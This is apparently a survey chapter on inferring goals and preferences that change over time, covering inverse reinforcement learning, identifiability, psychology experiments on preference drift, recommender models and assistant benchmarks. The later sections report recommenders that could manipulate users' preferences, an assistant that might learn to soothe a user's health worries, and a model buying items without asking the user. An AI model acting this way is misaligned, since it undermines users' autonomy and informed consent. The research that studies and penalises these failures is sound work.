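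### What the modeller has to supply

All these methods require a model of which actions were available to the agent and what each would have led to. In a labyrinth, the transition probabilities can be read from the floor plan. For the robot arm, Sheng and colleagues had to estimate them from the recordings, and about a quarter of the states visited in a typical trajectory appeared in it only once. Errors in these estimates carry over into the inferred reward, because the method finds the reward for an action by subtracting the value of what follows it.

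Zhu and colleagues also have a version that learns from samples and doesn't need the transition probabilities. They applied it to the behaviour of nine mice choosing between two spouts, only one of which gave water at a time. Once a mouse was choosing well, the experimenters switched which spout gave water. The state was the mouse's last three choices and their results. A longer history fitted the training data better but predicted new data worse.

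Most of these methods also require someone to choose the number of intentions. Statistical criteria help, but their results aren't always clear. PRISM's score on held-out labyrinth data rose with every added intention, from −0.87 with one to −0.52 with six, though more slowly after the third. On the robot data, it rose from −1.81 with two to −0.82 with six and did not level off. Sheng and colleagues stopped at four because the segments became too short to interpret. For the thirsty mice, Ashwood and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues settled on two intentions, while Ke and colleagues and Sheng and colleagues preferred three. When Ke and colleagues allowed a fourth, their method mainly split exploration into two similar maps.

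Finally, the modeller has to interpret the intentions, which needn't all be goals. Zhu and colleagues found three intentions in the mice at the spouts. Under the first, the mice stayed with a spout after a success and left it after a failure, and they chose correctly 86% of the time. Under the second, they chose at random after a failure and were correct 64% of the time. Under the third, they always tried the other spout and were correct 56% of the time. But all nine mice were short of water and probably wanted it throughout. They may have been switching between strategies for getting it, or between beliefs about which spout was working, and the method would still have given each of these its own reward function.

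## When can behaviour not show whether a goal has changed?

A woman has been on a diet for six months and has ordered salad at almost every lunch. Today she orders chocolate cake. If she keeps doing so, the methods of the previous section could tell her friends when her orders changed, but not why. At least five explanations fit what she did:

- **A new preference.** She no longer cares about losing weight.
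- **Noise.** She still prefers salad but doesn't always choose what she prefers.
- **Present bias.** She still wants to lose weight, but not as much as she wants the cake in front of her.
- **New information.** She has read that this cake contains hardly any sugar.
- **Learning.** She has never tried the cake and wants to find out whether she likes it.

Seeing what she orders tomorrow would help her friends with some of these. But even if they knew all of her behaviour, they couldn't tell whether her goal had changed without also assuming something about how often goals change and how well people pursue them.

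### A reward function that fits any behaviour

Suppose an observer knows exactly how likely an agent is to take each action, in every state and at every step. He assumes that the agent is entropy-regularised, which means that it maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The best policy for such an agent is a Boltzmann policy:

Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) + γ · (expected value of V_{t+1}(s′))

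V_t(s) = log Σ exp(Q_t(s, a))

π_t(a | s) = exp(Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s))

Here V_t(s) is the value of being in state s at step t, and it is 0 once the task is over. If the reward function may differ at every step, the observer can explain anything he sees by setting r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s). The proof takes three lines:

1. At the last step there is no future, so Q = log π and V = log Σ π = log 1 = 0.
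2. One step earlier, the future is therefore worth 0 in every state, so again Q = log π and V = 0. The same holds for each step before that.
3. The agent's best policy is therefore exp(Q_t − V_t) = exp(log π_t) = π_t, which is the behaviour he saw.

The only requirement is that every action has some chance of being taken. If the dieter orders salad 90% of the time and cake 10% of the time for six months, and the reverse after that, the reward for the first six months is log 0.9 = −0.11 for salad and log 0.1 = −2.30 for cake. The two rewards then swap.

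This explanation counts every change in behaviour as a change in reward, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the dieter has a race on Tuesday morning. Cake is always worth 1 to her and salad 0, but running the race the day after eating cake gives her a reward of −2. At lunch on Monday, cake is therefore worth 1 − 2 = −1, and she orders it 27% of the time. At lunch on Tuesday, after the race, cake is worth 1 and she orders it 73% of the time. An observer who uses the log-policy reward would conclude that her tastes had reversed overnight, although one fixed reward function explains her choices on both days.

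The log-policy reward is just one of infinitely many that fit. For any numbers ν_t(s) that are 0 after the last step, the observer can also use

r_t(s, a) = log π_t(a | s) + ν_t(s) − γ · (expected value of ν_{t+1}(s′))

The terms added to the reward are shaping potentials with the sign reversed, so they leave the best policy unchanged. A grid with 25 places, 5 actions and 50 steps has 6,250 rewards. The action probabilities for each place and step add up to 1, so the policy contains only 5,000 independent numbers, which leaves 1,250 degrees of freedom in the rewards.

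Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, found that an observer can recover an agent's reward function up to a constant if he sees the agent act on the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. But when goals can change, he can't be sure that the agent had the same reward function in the second environment.

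### Preferring few switches or few features

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour by preferring simple ones. In one version, they look for the sequence of reward functions that changes least often. Their algorithm starts at the end and finds the longest final stretch of time that a single reward function can explain. It then repeats this for the time before that stretch until it reaches the beginning. Because each stretch goes back as far as possible, no other solution can cover the whole period with fewer stretches. In the race example, one reward function covers both days, so the algorithm finds no switch.

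Shehab and colleagues prove that the algorithm always finds the smallest possible number of switches and runs in polynomial time. The dates of the switches are less certain, because several solutions can have equally few switches, in which case the algorithm returns the one with the earliest dates.

Their other version assumes that the reward functions are mixtures of a few feature maps, such as one for home and one for water. If the reward functions for the 50 steps form the columns of a matrix, two maps are enough exactly when the matrix has rank 2 or less. Minimising the rank is computationally hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is efficient. In a simulated grid, this method recovered both maps and their drifting weights. The maps aren't unique, because "home plus water" and "home minus water" can produce the same rewards with different weights, so the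 researchers had to align the recovered maps with the true ones before comparing them.

The recovered rewards also predicted an agent's choices well in a new setting. Shehab and colleagues learned the rewards from the agent's exact policy in an open grid, then used them to predict its choices in a grid with added walls. The log-likelihood was −1.252, almost as good as the −1.250 for the true rewards and better than the −1.324 for a single fixed reward function.

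These methods require the observer to know the transition probabilities and the agent's exact policy at every step, and the agent must be entropy-regularised. An observer who doesn't know the policy can estimate it from many runs, but only if the agent's goals change at the same steps in every run. The results below are for a 5 × 5 grid with 50 steps and five true goal changes.

| Recorded trajectories | Average number of switches found |
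|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

Real people don't repeat the same fifty lunches 200,000 times. With less data the method finds fewer goal switches, so finding none is weak evidence that the goal stayed the same. By preferring few switches, the method also assumes that the agent's goals rarely change, which is more plausible for careers than for thirst.

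### Separating what people want from how well they plan

So far, we have assumed that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner, which turns reward functions into policies and contains all the person's biases. A pair fits if p(R) is the policy the observer sees.

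Every reward function belongs to some pair that fits, because a planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed policy anyway. Here are some of the pairs that fit the dieter:

| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To lose weight | Sensibly, but with a weakness for cake |
| To gain weight | The exact reverse of the planner above |
| Nothing | She follows her policy regardless |
| To do whatever she does at each moment | Perfectly |
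| To avoid whatever she does at each moment | As badly as possible |

All five pairs predict the same behaviour in every situation, so watching her in new environments can't separate them, although it could in the setting Cao and colleagues studied. Acting on the wrong pair can also cause a large loss. Without assumptions about the planner, whatever an assistant does for her, its loss is at least half the maximum under some reward function that fits her behaviour.

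Preferring simpler pairs of planner and reward function does not rule out the silly ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose the shortest program for the dieter's policy has 1,000 bits, and a basic operation, such as applying a planner to a reward function, takes 10. Any pair that fits her behaviour yields the policy with 10 more bits, so no such pair can be shorter than 990. The pair in which she wants nothing takes about 1,010 bits, close to the minimum, because it adds very little to the policy itself. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few bits, so the pair in which she wants to gain weight is about as simple as the one in which she wants to lose it.

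They also conjecture that the pair most of us would accept is much longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify when each of her biases operates and how strongly. The rest of their argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character.

If a person's goals can change, the same ambiguity applies to the change. The dieter's friends can say that she has stopped wanting to lose weight, or that she wants it as much as ever but has become worse at resisting cake. R changes in the first account and p changes in the second, and both accounts are consistent with every lunch she has eaten.

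Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of inferring preferences. People regularly judge each other's preferences and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One might be that people don't systematically aim for the opposite of what they want, which would rule out two of the five pairs above.

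Another kind of evidence is how the agent reaches its decisions. In an appendix, the paper describes Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and decides to call. Her opponent Bob is playing so confidently that he may have the one hand that beats hers. Alice may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. If Alice were a program, someone could read her code to see whether she called because her estimated chance of winning was above 0.5 or because it was below. But they would have to know that the variable labelled "chance of winning" really stands for that, and a human brain doesn't have labelled variables.

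### Assuming particular mistakes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, show what an observer can infer if he assumes that people make only certain kinds of mistakes. Their agents can have false beliefs and a form of present bias, either naive or sophisticated, and their choices can include some noise. The observer uses Bayes' rule to infer all of these together with the preferences, as in the example of the woman crossing the square.

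In one example, an agent eats at a doughnut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once, taking a longer route to the café that avoids a doughnut shop. The detour makes sense if she prefers the café and knows she would give in to temptation on the shorter route. The model puts the probability that she prefers the café at 0.59, although counting her choices alone would suggest that she prefers doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought she preferred the café, but with a margin of error of 7 points, this doesn't establish that most people would.

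The other experiments suggest that people rely on what they already know about the agent. In one, 120 people first saw trips that suggested a preference for the café, and they knew the agent had accurate information. When the agent then headed for the café but stopped at a doughnut shop, they rated temptation the most plausible explanation. In another, 31 people saw much the same path without this background. They more often thought the agent liked that particular shop or didn't know about a nearer one.

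None of these agents changes its preferences. The model can explain inconsistencies only by beliefs, bias or noise. Adding preference change to these explanations would be easy, but the conclusion would then depend on how common the observer initially thought such changes were.

### Tastes that a person is still discovering

Someone who is learning what she likes will also make different choices over time, even if her tastes stay the same. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) adapts a standard model in which a person repeatedly chooses among options whose average rewards she doesn't know. In this version, she asks for an option, a robot decides which one she gets, and she receives the reward. The robot sees her requests but not her rewards.

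If she already knew her tastes and only made random mistakes, the robot could order whatever she asked for most often. This rule can fail if she is still learning her tastes. Suppose fruit is always worth 0.5 to her, while cake is worth 1 on four days out of five and 0 on the fifth, for an average of 0.8. If her first slice of cake is worth 0, she may go back to fruit for good. The robot then concludes that fruit is her favourite and never gives her cake again. It would do better to make her try every option occasionally, less often as time goes on, and otherwise order what she has requested most. Chan and colleagues prove that the robot then ends up ordering the best option almost all the time, provided she most often asks for whatever has been best so far.

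They also ran simulations with four options and 50 rounds. One simulated person usually chose the option that had been best so far and otherwise chose at random. A robot that modelled her learning raised her total reward by 2.13, while one that assumed she already knew her tastes lowered it by 3.95. Another person repeated a choice after a success and switched after a failure. She did poorly on her own but was easy to help, because each request showed whether she had liked the last option. A robot with the right model of her learning raised her reward by 3.75, while one that assumed she knew her tastes lowered it by 1.97. The simulated people followed simple rules, and robots with the wrong model of how a person learns often did harm too. As with the mice at the two spouts, someone fitting a switching model to such learners could mistake a change in what they know for a change of goal.

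How much a learner's choices reveal about her preferences depends on how she learns. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove that if an observer knows only that her average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero, he can identify only her best action. A diner who always orders salad may like cake just as much or find it disgusting. If her choices instead settle into a Boltzmann policy, in which she picks better options more often, and he knows the level of noise, he can use how often she picks each option to work out how strongly she prefers one to another. His estimate improves over time because her true tastes are fixed. If they drifted, his estimate would mix old tastes with new ones.

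A learning program can reveal its reward more directly. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, consider an agent that adjusts its policy parameters θ at each step by

change in θ = α · γ^t · reward · (gradient of log π)

where α is the learning rate. An observer who knew everything else in this equation could solve it for the reward. At t = 0, with α = 0.1 and a gradient of 0.5, a change of 0.04 means that the reward was 0.8.

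The observer can't see θ, so he estimates the policy from a bundle of B consecutive trajectories and compares it with the estimate from the next bundle. A small bundle contains too little data, while in a large one the policy changes too much between the beginning and the end. With high probability, the average squared error of the estimated policy is at most

4γ(B − 1)ε/(1 − γ) + 4 ln(N/δ)/(BT) + 2ε²(B − 1)²

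where ε is the most the policy can change from one trajectory to the next, T is the length of a trajectory, N is the number of candidate policies, and δ controls the chance that the bound fails. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.0001, T = 100 and ln(N/δ) = 10, the bound is 0.40 for one trajectory, 0.07 for ten and 0.36 for a hundred. Sivakumar and colleagues assume that the observer knows the learning rule and the learning rate, which is realistic for some programs but not for people. They also assume that the reward is fixed, so the method would misread a change of goal as more learning.

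### Data that would separate the explanations

The dieter's friends can look for situations in which the five explanations predict different orders.

| Explanation | At later lunches | When she orders a day ahead | After she hears that the cake is full of sugar |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preference | Mostly cake | Mostly cake | Mostly cake |
| Noise | Occasional cake | Occasional cake | Occasional cake |
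| Present bias | Mostly cake | Mostly salad | Mostly cake |
| New information | Mostly cake | Mostly cake | Mostly salad |
| Learning | Various dishes, then a favourite | Dishes she hasn't tried | Other dishes she hasn't tried |

Repeated choices in the same setting can rule out noise, but they can't distinguish a new preference from present bias. If either would lead a diner to order cake 80% of the time, observing a hundred more lunches won't change the odds between them. Changing the setting can distinguish them. Suppose that when she orders a day ahead, she would choose cake 80% of the time with a new preference but only 20% with present bias, and salad otherwise. Each salad she orders in advance is then four times as likely under present bias, so three salads favour present bias by 4³ = 64 to 1.

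This calculation assumes that she has the same goal when she orders as when she eats. An observer who lets goals change at any moment can still say that she wants salad every evening and cake every noon. Her friends must therefore assume some limit on how often her goals change, as Shehab and colleagues do by preferring few switches.

Asking her would be quicker, but her answer is also behaviour, and it helps only if she knows her own reasons and reports them honestly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that what people say about their own values can depend on the order of the questions. An answer is most useful if her friends can check it. If she says the cake has hardly any sugar, they can show her the label and see what she orders next.

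Her earlier commitments are evidence too, though they can be out of date. Paying in January for a meal plan without desserts shows what she wanted then. If she renews the plan in June, a week after eating the cake, she probably still wants to lose weight. If she cancels it one morning when there is no cake around, temptation is unlikely to be the reason.

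## How well do these models predict people whose preferences drift?

Psychologists can study preference change by asking the same people the same question twice and controlling much of what happens in between. Their experiments show that preferences do change, though often only slightly and under particular conditions. It is much less clear whether formal models can predict these changes, because researchers have tested most of the models only on simulated users.

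### Exposure, satiation and choice

People often like something more after encountering it several times, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In *Listen, Learn, Like!*, 21 people rated melodies they had heard 0, 2, 8 or 32 times. They liked the melodies heard 32 times more than the new ones, but no other difference between exposure levels was statistically significant. In an experiment from *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect*, 24 people rated familiar advertising images higher than new ones, on average. The average difference was 0.48 times its standard deviation across people. If these differences follow a normal distribution, about 68% of people preferred the familiar images and the rest preferred the new ones.

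Whether repetition increases liking depends on the timing and number of showings. *When twice is better than once* reports that repetition increased liking only if other items came in between. According to *Headlines win elections*, about 10 showings produce a reliable effect, but for some kinds of material the effect reverses, especially after 30 or more. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* reports no exposure effect for portraits, but an experiment with only 24 participants, like this one, would miss an effect as large as the one for the adverts about 40% of the time.

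Satiation works in the opposite direction. In *Changing the Tune*, listeners heard music expressing one emotion one, two, four or eight times, and also rated music expressing a contrasting emotion. The more often they heard the first kind of music, the less they liked it, while their liking for the other kind showed no such trend. Repetition explained about 13% of the variation in ratings left after accounting for other factors.

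Making a choice may also change preferences, but this is hard to measure. In the classic experiment, people rate some items, choose between two of them, and then rate them again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected item's tends to fall. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* explains how this can happen even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman gives two posters 5 out of 10 each, but her ratings are imprecise and she really values one at 5.5 and the other at 4.5. She will probably choose the first, and her next ratings will average 5.5 and 4.5, so the gap grows from 0 to 1 on average although her preferences are the same. The psychologists Chen and Risen demonstrated this by having people complete both ratings before choosing. The gap still grew, although the later choice couldn't have caused it.

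Experimenters can avoid the problem by having people choose blind, so that their choices can't reflect their tastes. *Relation between choice-induced preference change and depression* reports that 44 people who chose blind between landscapes they liked equally did not significantly change their ratings, though the paper notes that the effect is small when it occurs. Researchers also disagree about how long such changes last. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes one study in which changed ratings of books lasted at least 30 minutes, and another in which changed ratings of jobs had disappeared after 90 minutes.

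### Moral judgements from one session to the next

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked people three times, 6 to 8 days apart, to judge the same acts in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, report that 8–20% of these participants changed sides.

Boerstler and colleagues then ran their own studies, in which participants decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six cases appeared in every session. In the larger study, which analyzed 52 people, participants gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time in the three easy cases and 86–88% of the time in the three controversial ones. At 86%, a person's answers on two occasions will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86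 × 0.14). Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated this with 404 people, who completed three to five sessions of 60 cases each. On average, participants departed from their usual answer in 6–20% of repetitions, depending on the case. Answers varied most when a participant found the two patients hard to separate, as measured by the weights she gave to features such as years on the waiting list, which were estimated from her other answers. A Boltzmann policy predicts the same pattern. If two patients score 2 and 1.8, she picks the higher-scoring one 55% of the time, but if they score 5 and 1, she picks it 98% of the time. A fixed ranking with noise can therefore explain many of the changed answers.

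Keswani and colleagues also looked for drift by fitting a separate model to each person's answers in each session. If people's answers were only noisy, two models of the same person should agree equally well whether the sessions were two days apart or ten. Agreement fell slightly as the gap grew, with a rank correlation of −0.12.

The researchers also report that the least stable participants increasingly changed how they weighted different features over the sessions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because their measure adds up the squared changes between consecutive sessions. It can therefore never fall, and errors in estimating the weights from 60 answers would also make it rise. More stable participants came to rely on fewer features, but Keswani and colleagues point out that the choices alone can't show whether these participants had settled on what matters or were tired.

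### A taste vector that moves

Recommender systems often represent a user's tastes as a vector p, with one number for each kind of content, and each item as another vector v. The user's predicted liking for the item is the dot product p · v. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022), Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern analyse a model in which tastes move towards content that the user likes and away from content that she dislikes:

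p′ = p + η(p · v)v, rescaled to length 1

The number η sets how fast tastes change. Suppose η = 0.5 and a viewer's tastes are (0.6, 0.8), where the first number is for comedies and the second for documentaries. A streaming service shows her three comedies, each with v = (1, 0).

1. She likes the first comedy at 0.6, so the rule adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the first number. This gives (0.9, 0.8), which has length 1.20, and dividing by that length gives (0.75, 0.66).
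2. The second comedy adds 0.37 to the first number, and rescaling gives (0.86, 0.51).
3. The third adds 0.43, and she ends at (0.93, 0.37).

The viewer started out preferring documentaries and now strongly prefers comedies. Other simple rules give very different results. One way to model mere exposure is p′ = 0.8p + 0.2v, which moves the viewer's tastes towards whatever she sees, even if she dislikes it. Satiation can be modelled by putting a minus sign in front of η in Dean and Morgenstern's rule. The table shows how much she likes comedies.

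| Rule | Before | After 1 comedy | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Morgenstern, starting from liking | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Dean and Morgenstern, starting from dislike | −0.60 | −0.75 | −0.86 | −0.93 |
| Mere exposure, starting from dislike | −0.60 | −0.28 | −0.02 | 0.18 |
| Satiation, starting from liking | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

In the second and third rows, the same viewer watches the same comedies, but she ends up hating them under one rule and mildly liking them under the other. The exposure experiments don't settle which rule is right, because averages over all participants don't show what happens to people who start out disliking something.

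Dean and Morgenstern prove that pleasing users is almost trivially easy if their rule holds, since a recommender can repeat one kind of content until the user loves it. They therefore study how to keep tastes where they are. In the example, the service can alternate comedies with documentaries. If we leave the rescaling to the end, a comedy changes the viewer's tastes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.9, 0.8), and a documentary then changes them to (0.9, 1.2), which has the same proportions as at the start. These results apply to real viewers only to the extent that the rule describes how their tastes change.

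Mihaela Curmei and her co-authors argue in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) that modellers should start from effects that psychologists have already found. They modelled mere exposure (people come to like what is familiar), operant conditioning (rewards reinforce behaviour) and hedonic adaptation (people get used to what they have). In simulations, the three models produced clearly different behaviour. The paper also shows that measures of engagement and diversity can fail to reveal whether a recommender is serving its users well. These models have a better foundation than an equation chosen for convenience, but the paper still tests them on simulated users.

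In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and three co-authors propose a way to estimate how a new recommender would change users' preferences before an operator switches it on. They train a model on records of past users to predict how people respond to what they see, and this model implicitly learns how their preferences change. They then run the new recommender on the model and compare the resulting preferences with a baseline, such as the preferences users would develop without the system's interference. If the viewer's liking for comedies would rise from 0.60 to 0.93 with the new recommender but only to 0.65 under the baseline, the induced shift is 0.28. A designer who considers such shifts unacceptable can penalise them when training the recommender.

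In the experiments, the estimates were accurate and the penalty prevented manipulative behaviour, but all the users were simulated. The researchers could therefore check their estimates against the users' true preferences, which nobody can do with real people. The records also limit what the model can predict reliably. If the old recommender never showed anyone ten comedies in a row, the model has to extrapolate to predict how that would affect people's preferences.

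### Giving older comparisons less weight

Developers train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of answers. They usually assume that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the answers' rewards, which are fixed. Direct preference optimisation, a common method, trains the model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. In 2024, Son and colleagues proposed a non-stationary version that lets the rewards vary over time and weights a comparison of age k by γ^k.

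Suppose a user chose the shorter answer in 80 of 100 comparisons in January, but in only 20 of 100 in June. With equal weights, the model estimates that she prefers short answers 50% of the time. If each month's comparisons get 0.8 times the weight of the next month's, January's count 0.8⁵ = 0.33 times as much as June's, and the estimate falls to 35%. A factor of 0.5 gives 22%, close to her current 20%. But if her taste had never changed, a factor of 0.5 would make the estimate from her 200 comparisons only about as precise as one from 106 equally weighted comparisons.

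Son and colleagues tested the method by using existing reward models to simulate drift in standard datasets. It clearly outperformed methods that ignore time, and did no worse when preferences stayed the same. Keswani and colleagues mention other methods that make training robust to noisy answers, which could have the opposite effect. If a user suddenly gives several unusual answers, a recency-weighted method treats them as a new taste, while a noise-robust one may treat them as mistakes. Developers therefore need to know why the user's answers changed to choose a method.

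Drift also causes problems when a program uses earlier answers to decide what to ask next. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people whose moral preferences changed after the first few questions. When the cases had few features, a Bayesian method for choosing questions recovered quickly and beat random questioning. When the cases had many features and preferences changed drastically, neither of the two methods tested beat random questioning, and sometimes they did worse, because they chose questions based on outdated answers.

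### Assistants with users who change

*ACCORD* (2026) tests whether a language model can follow a user's preferences when it shops or books travel for them. A second language model plays the user in 100 shopping scenarios and 100 travel scenarios. Some preferences are firm but unstated, and others are flexible. Some are impossible to satisfy, so the user has to accept an alternative, such as vanilla protein powder if strawberry is unavailable. A "triggered" preference appears only when the assistant mentions a feature that the user hadn't considered. In one example, a runner realises that he wants carbon-fibre plates when he hears of a shoe that has them.

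The table shows how well two of the five models satisfied each kind of preference when they completed the task, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Kind of preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | GPT-5.1, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstated | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Impossible | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
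| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

No model satisfied every preference in more than 29% of shopping tasks or 21% of travel tasks. *ACCORD* describes triggered preferences as the hardest kind throughout, but three of the five models scored lower on impossible preferences in travel. The low scores on triggered preferences in shopping are also based on only about 35 of them. A typical mistake was to act without asking. In more than half of its completed shopping tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 bought something without sending the user a message. Prompting the models to consider their uncertainty before each step didn't reliably help. With that prompt, Llama-3.1-70B asked so many questions that it completed only 23% of travel tasks, down from 96%. None of the models is newer than 2025, so current assistants may do better.

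Few of these preferences change in the strict sense. A shopper who settles for vanilla may always have preferred strawberry to vanilla and vanilla to nothing. Each task also takes place in a single conversation, so it can't show whether an assistant notices that someone wants different things a month later.

PersonaMem-Evo, one of three benchmarks in *EvoArena* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to this. It has 505 multiple-choice questions about ten invented people. Each person has a conversation history of around 600 messages in which their preferences show only indirectly. For example, someone enjoys intense hiking, avoids it after an injury and later takes up gentle trail walks. The assistant has to pick which of four options best fits the history, and the wrong options may include ones that would have suited an earlier preference.

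Eight models using the same memory system scored between 40.0% (GPT-5.5) and 51.5% (Kimi K2.6), where guessing would score 25%. In one set of results that Xu and colleagues break down by question type, accuracy was 47% on questions that required following a preference over time and 30% on those that required weighing two competing preferences. The memory contained all the necessary evidence for 92% of the questions about change over time, so the main problem was finding or using the evidence, not storing it.

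EvoMem, the proposed remedy, records each revision to the memory, including the old entry, the new one and the reason for the change. Recency weighting would gradually discard the hiker's first preference, whereas EvoMem keeps it in case it becomes relevant again after he recovers. With EvoMem, average accuracy on PersonaMem-Evo rose from 47.3% to 49.0%, although one model got worse. These scores measure how well assistants recover changes scripted into the benchmark's histories, so they can't show whether real people change in similar ways.

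### Changing the answers but not the preferences

A person's stated preferences can also shift because she interprets the question differently. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) studied this with a driving game. Players lose 1 point for each move, gain 1 for each coin and gain 50 for reaching the goal. Suppose a player starts five moves from the goal and compares two three-move routes.

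| | Points so far | Best possible from there | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects two coins, ends six moves from the goal | −1 | 44 | 43 |
| Heads straight on, ends two moves from the goal | −3 | 48 | 45 |

Someone who compares the points so far prefers the first route, while someone who compares how well each route was chosen prefers the second, even though both people have the same reward function. A learning algorithm that assumes the wrong comparison will infer the wrong rewards.

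Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught participants the scoring rules, then tried to get them to compare routes either by points so far or by the quality of the choices. Showing the relevant number beside each route and training people to calculate it both brought answers closer to the target comparison. Both effects were statistically significant for either target. When the researchers trained people on one game and tested them on another, the effect carried over for points so far but not for the quality of the choices, which is harder to calculate. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some comparisons in some settings.

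These experiments show that people's stated preferences can change while the rewards stay the same. Kanwal and Tran cite a well-known example from medicine, in which people favour a treatment more when told its survival rate than when told its death rate. If researchers change the wording or the instructions between two surveys, they may see drift where there is none. But the participants in the driving game were applying rules they had just learned, and their own tastes may be harder or easier to influence. The experiments also didn't test whether the effects of the training lasted.

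### Predicting the same people later

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each participant's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions. In the larger study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of all possible cases. Models of different people agreed on 73%, though these were trained on every session and so had more data. To estimate how much disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, the researchers used a perfectly consistent rule to answer the same cases and fitted models to those answers. These models agreed on 89%, so about half of the disagreement between two models of the same person could arise even if the person never wavered.

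Keswani and colleagues used models trained on one session to predict the same people's answers in later ones. For the 153 least stable participants, the error grew with the number of questions since training. The increase was statistically significant for models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions, and fell just short of significance for those trained on the second. Constant noise would have made the predictions equally inaccurate however many questions had passed, so this is the most direct evidence in these studies that fitted preferences go out of date.

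Growing tiredness could have the same effect by making later answers noisier. Researchers could tell drift from noise by training a model on half of the last session and testing it on the other half. If people's priorities had drifted, the model should predict about as well as a first-session model predicts the first session, but if their answers had become noisier, it should do worse. The study also lasted at most two weeks, and its participants were laypeople making decisions about imaginary patients. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, only about a third completed enough sessions for the analysis, and those who dropped out may have been less consistent.

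This shows that a model with fixed preferences can fail on real people over time, but it doesn't show that a model of drift does better. The tests of the taste-vector rules, the estimates of induced shifts and the recency-weighted training described above all used simulated people or simulated drift. The kidney data would allow a first comparison on real people. Recency weighting should improve predictions for participants whose priorities drifted and worsen them for those who merely answered inconsistently.

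## Which of a person's changing preferences should an AI system serve?

Even a system that could predict exactly how a person's preferences will change would still have to decide which of them to act on. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now, and if it agrees, it breaks an instruction she gave for this situation. The assistant may also have helped cause the change. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it could have learned to soothe her worries about her health, because she is easier to satisfy without them.

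### A reward function for each self

Carroll and colleagues model such cases as a Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- a set of states s
- a set of reward parameters θ, each of which stands for a cognitive state of the person, including her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she evaluates things
- the actions a that the system can take
- the transition probabilities P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), through which an action can change the person as well as her surroundings
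- a family of reward functions R_θ(s, a, s′), one for each θ

The model adds up rewards without discounting over a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. We write R(t; θ) for the reward that cognitive state θ assigns to what happens at step t. The model also assumes that the system knows all five parts. No real system does, but with this assumption, any remaining difficulty doesn't come from poor inference.

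A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it maximises the expected sum of R(t; θ) over every step, including steps at which the person will be in another cognitive state. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the person could reach. In that case, someone has to choose which values of θ to use to evaluate policies.

The paper's main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The rewards below come from another example in the paper with the same mathematical structure.

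| Who evaluates the step | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. Conspiracy-theorist Bob always wants to see them. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

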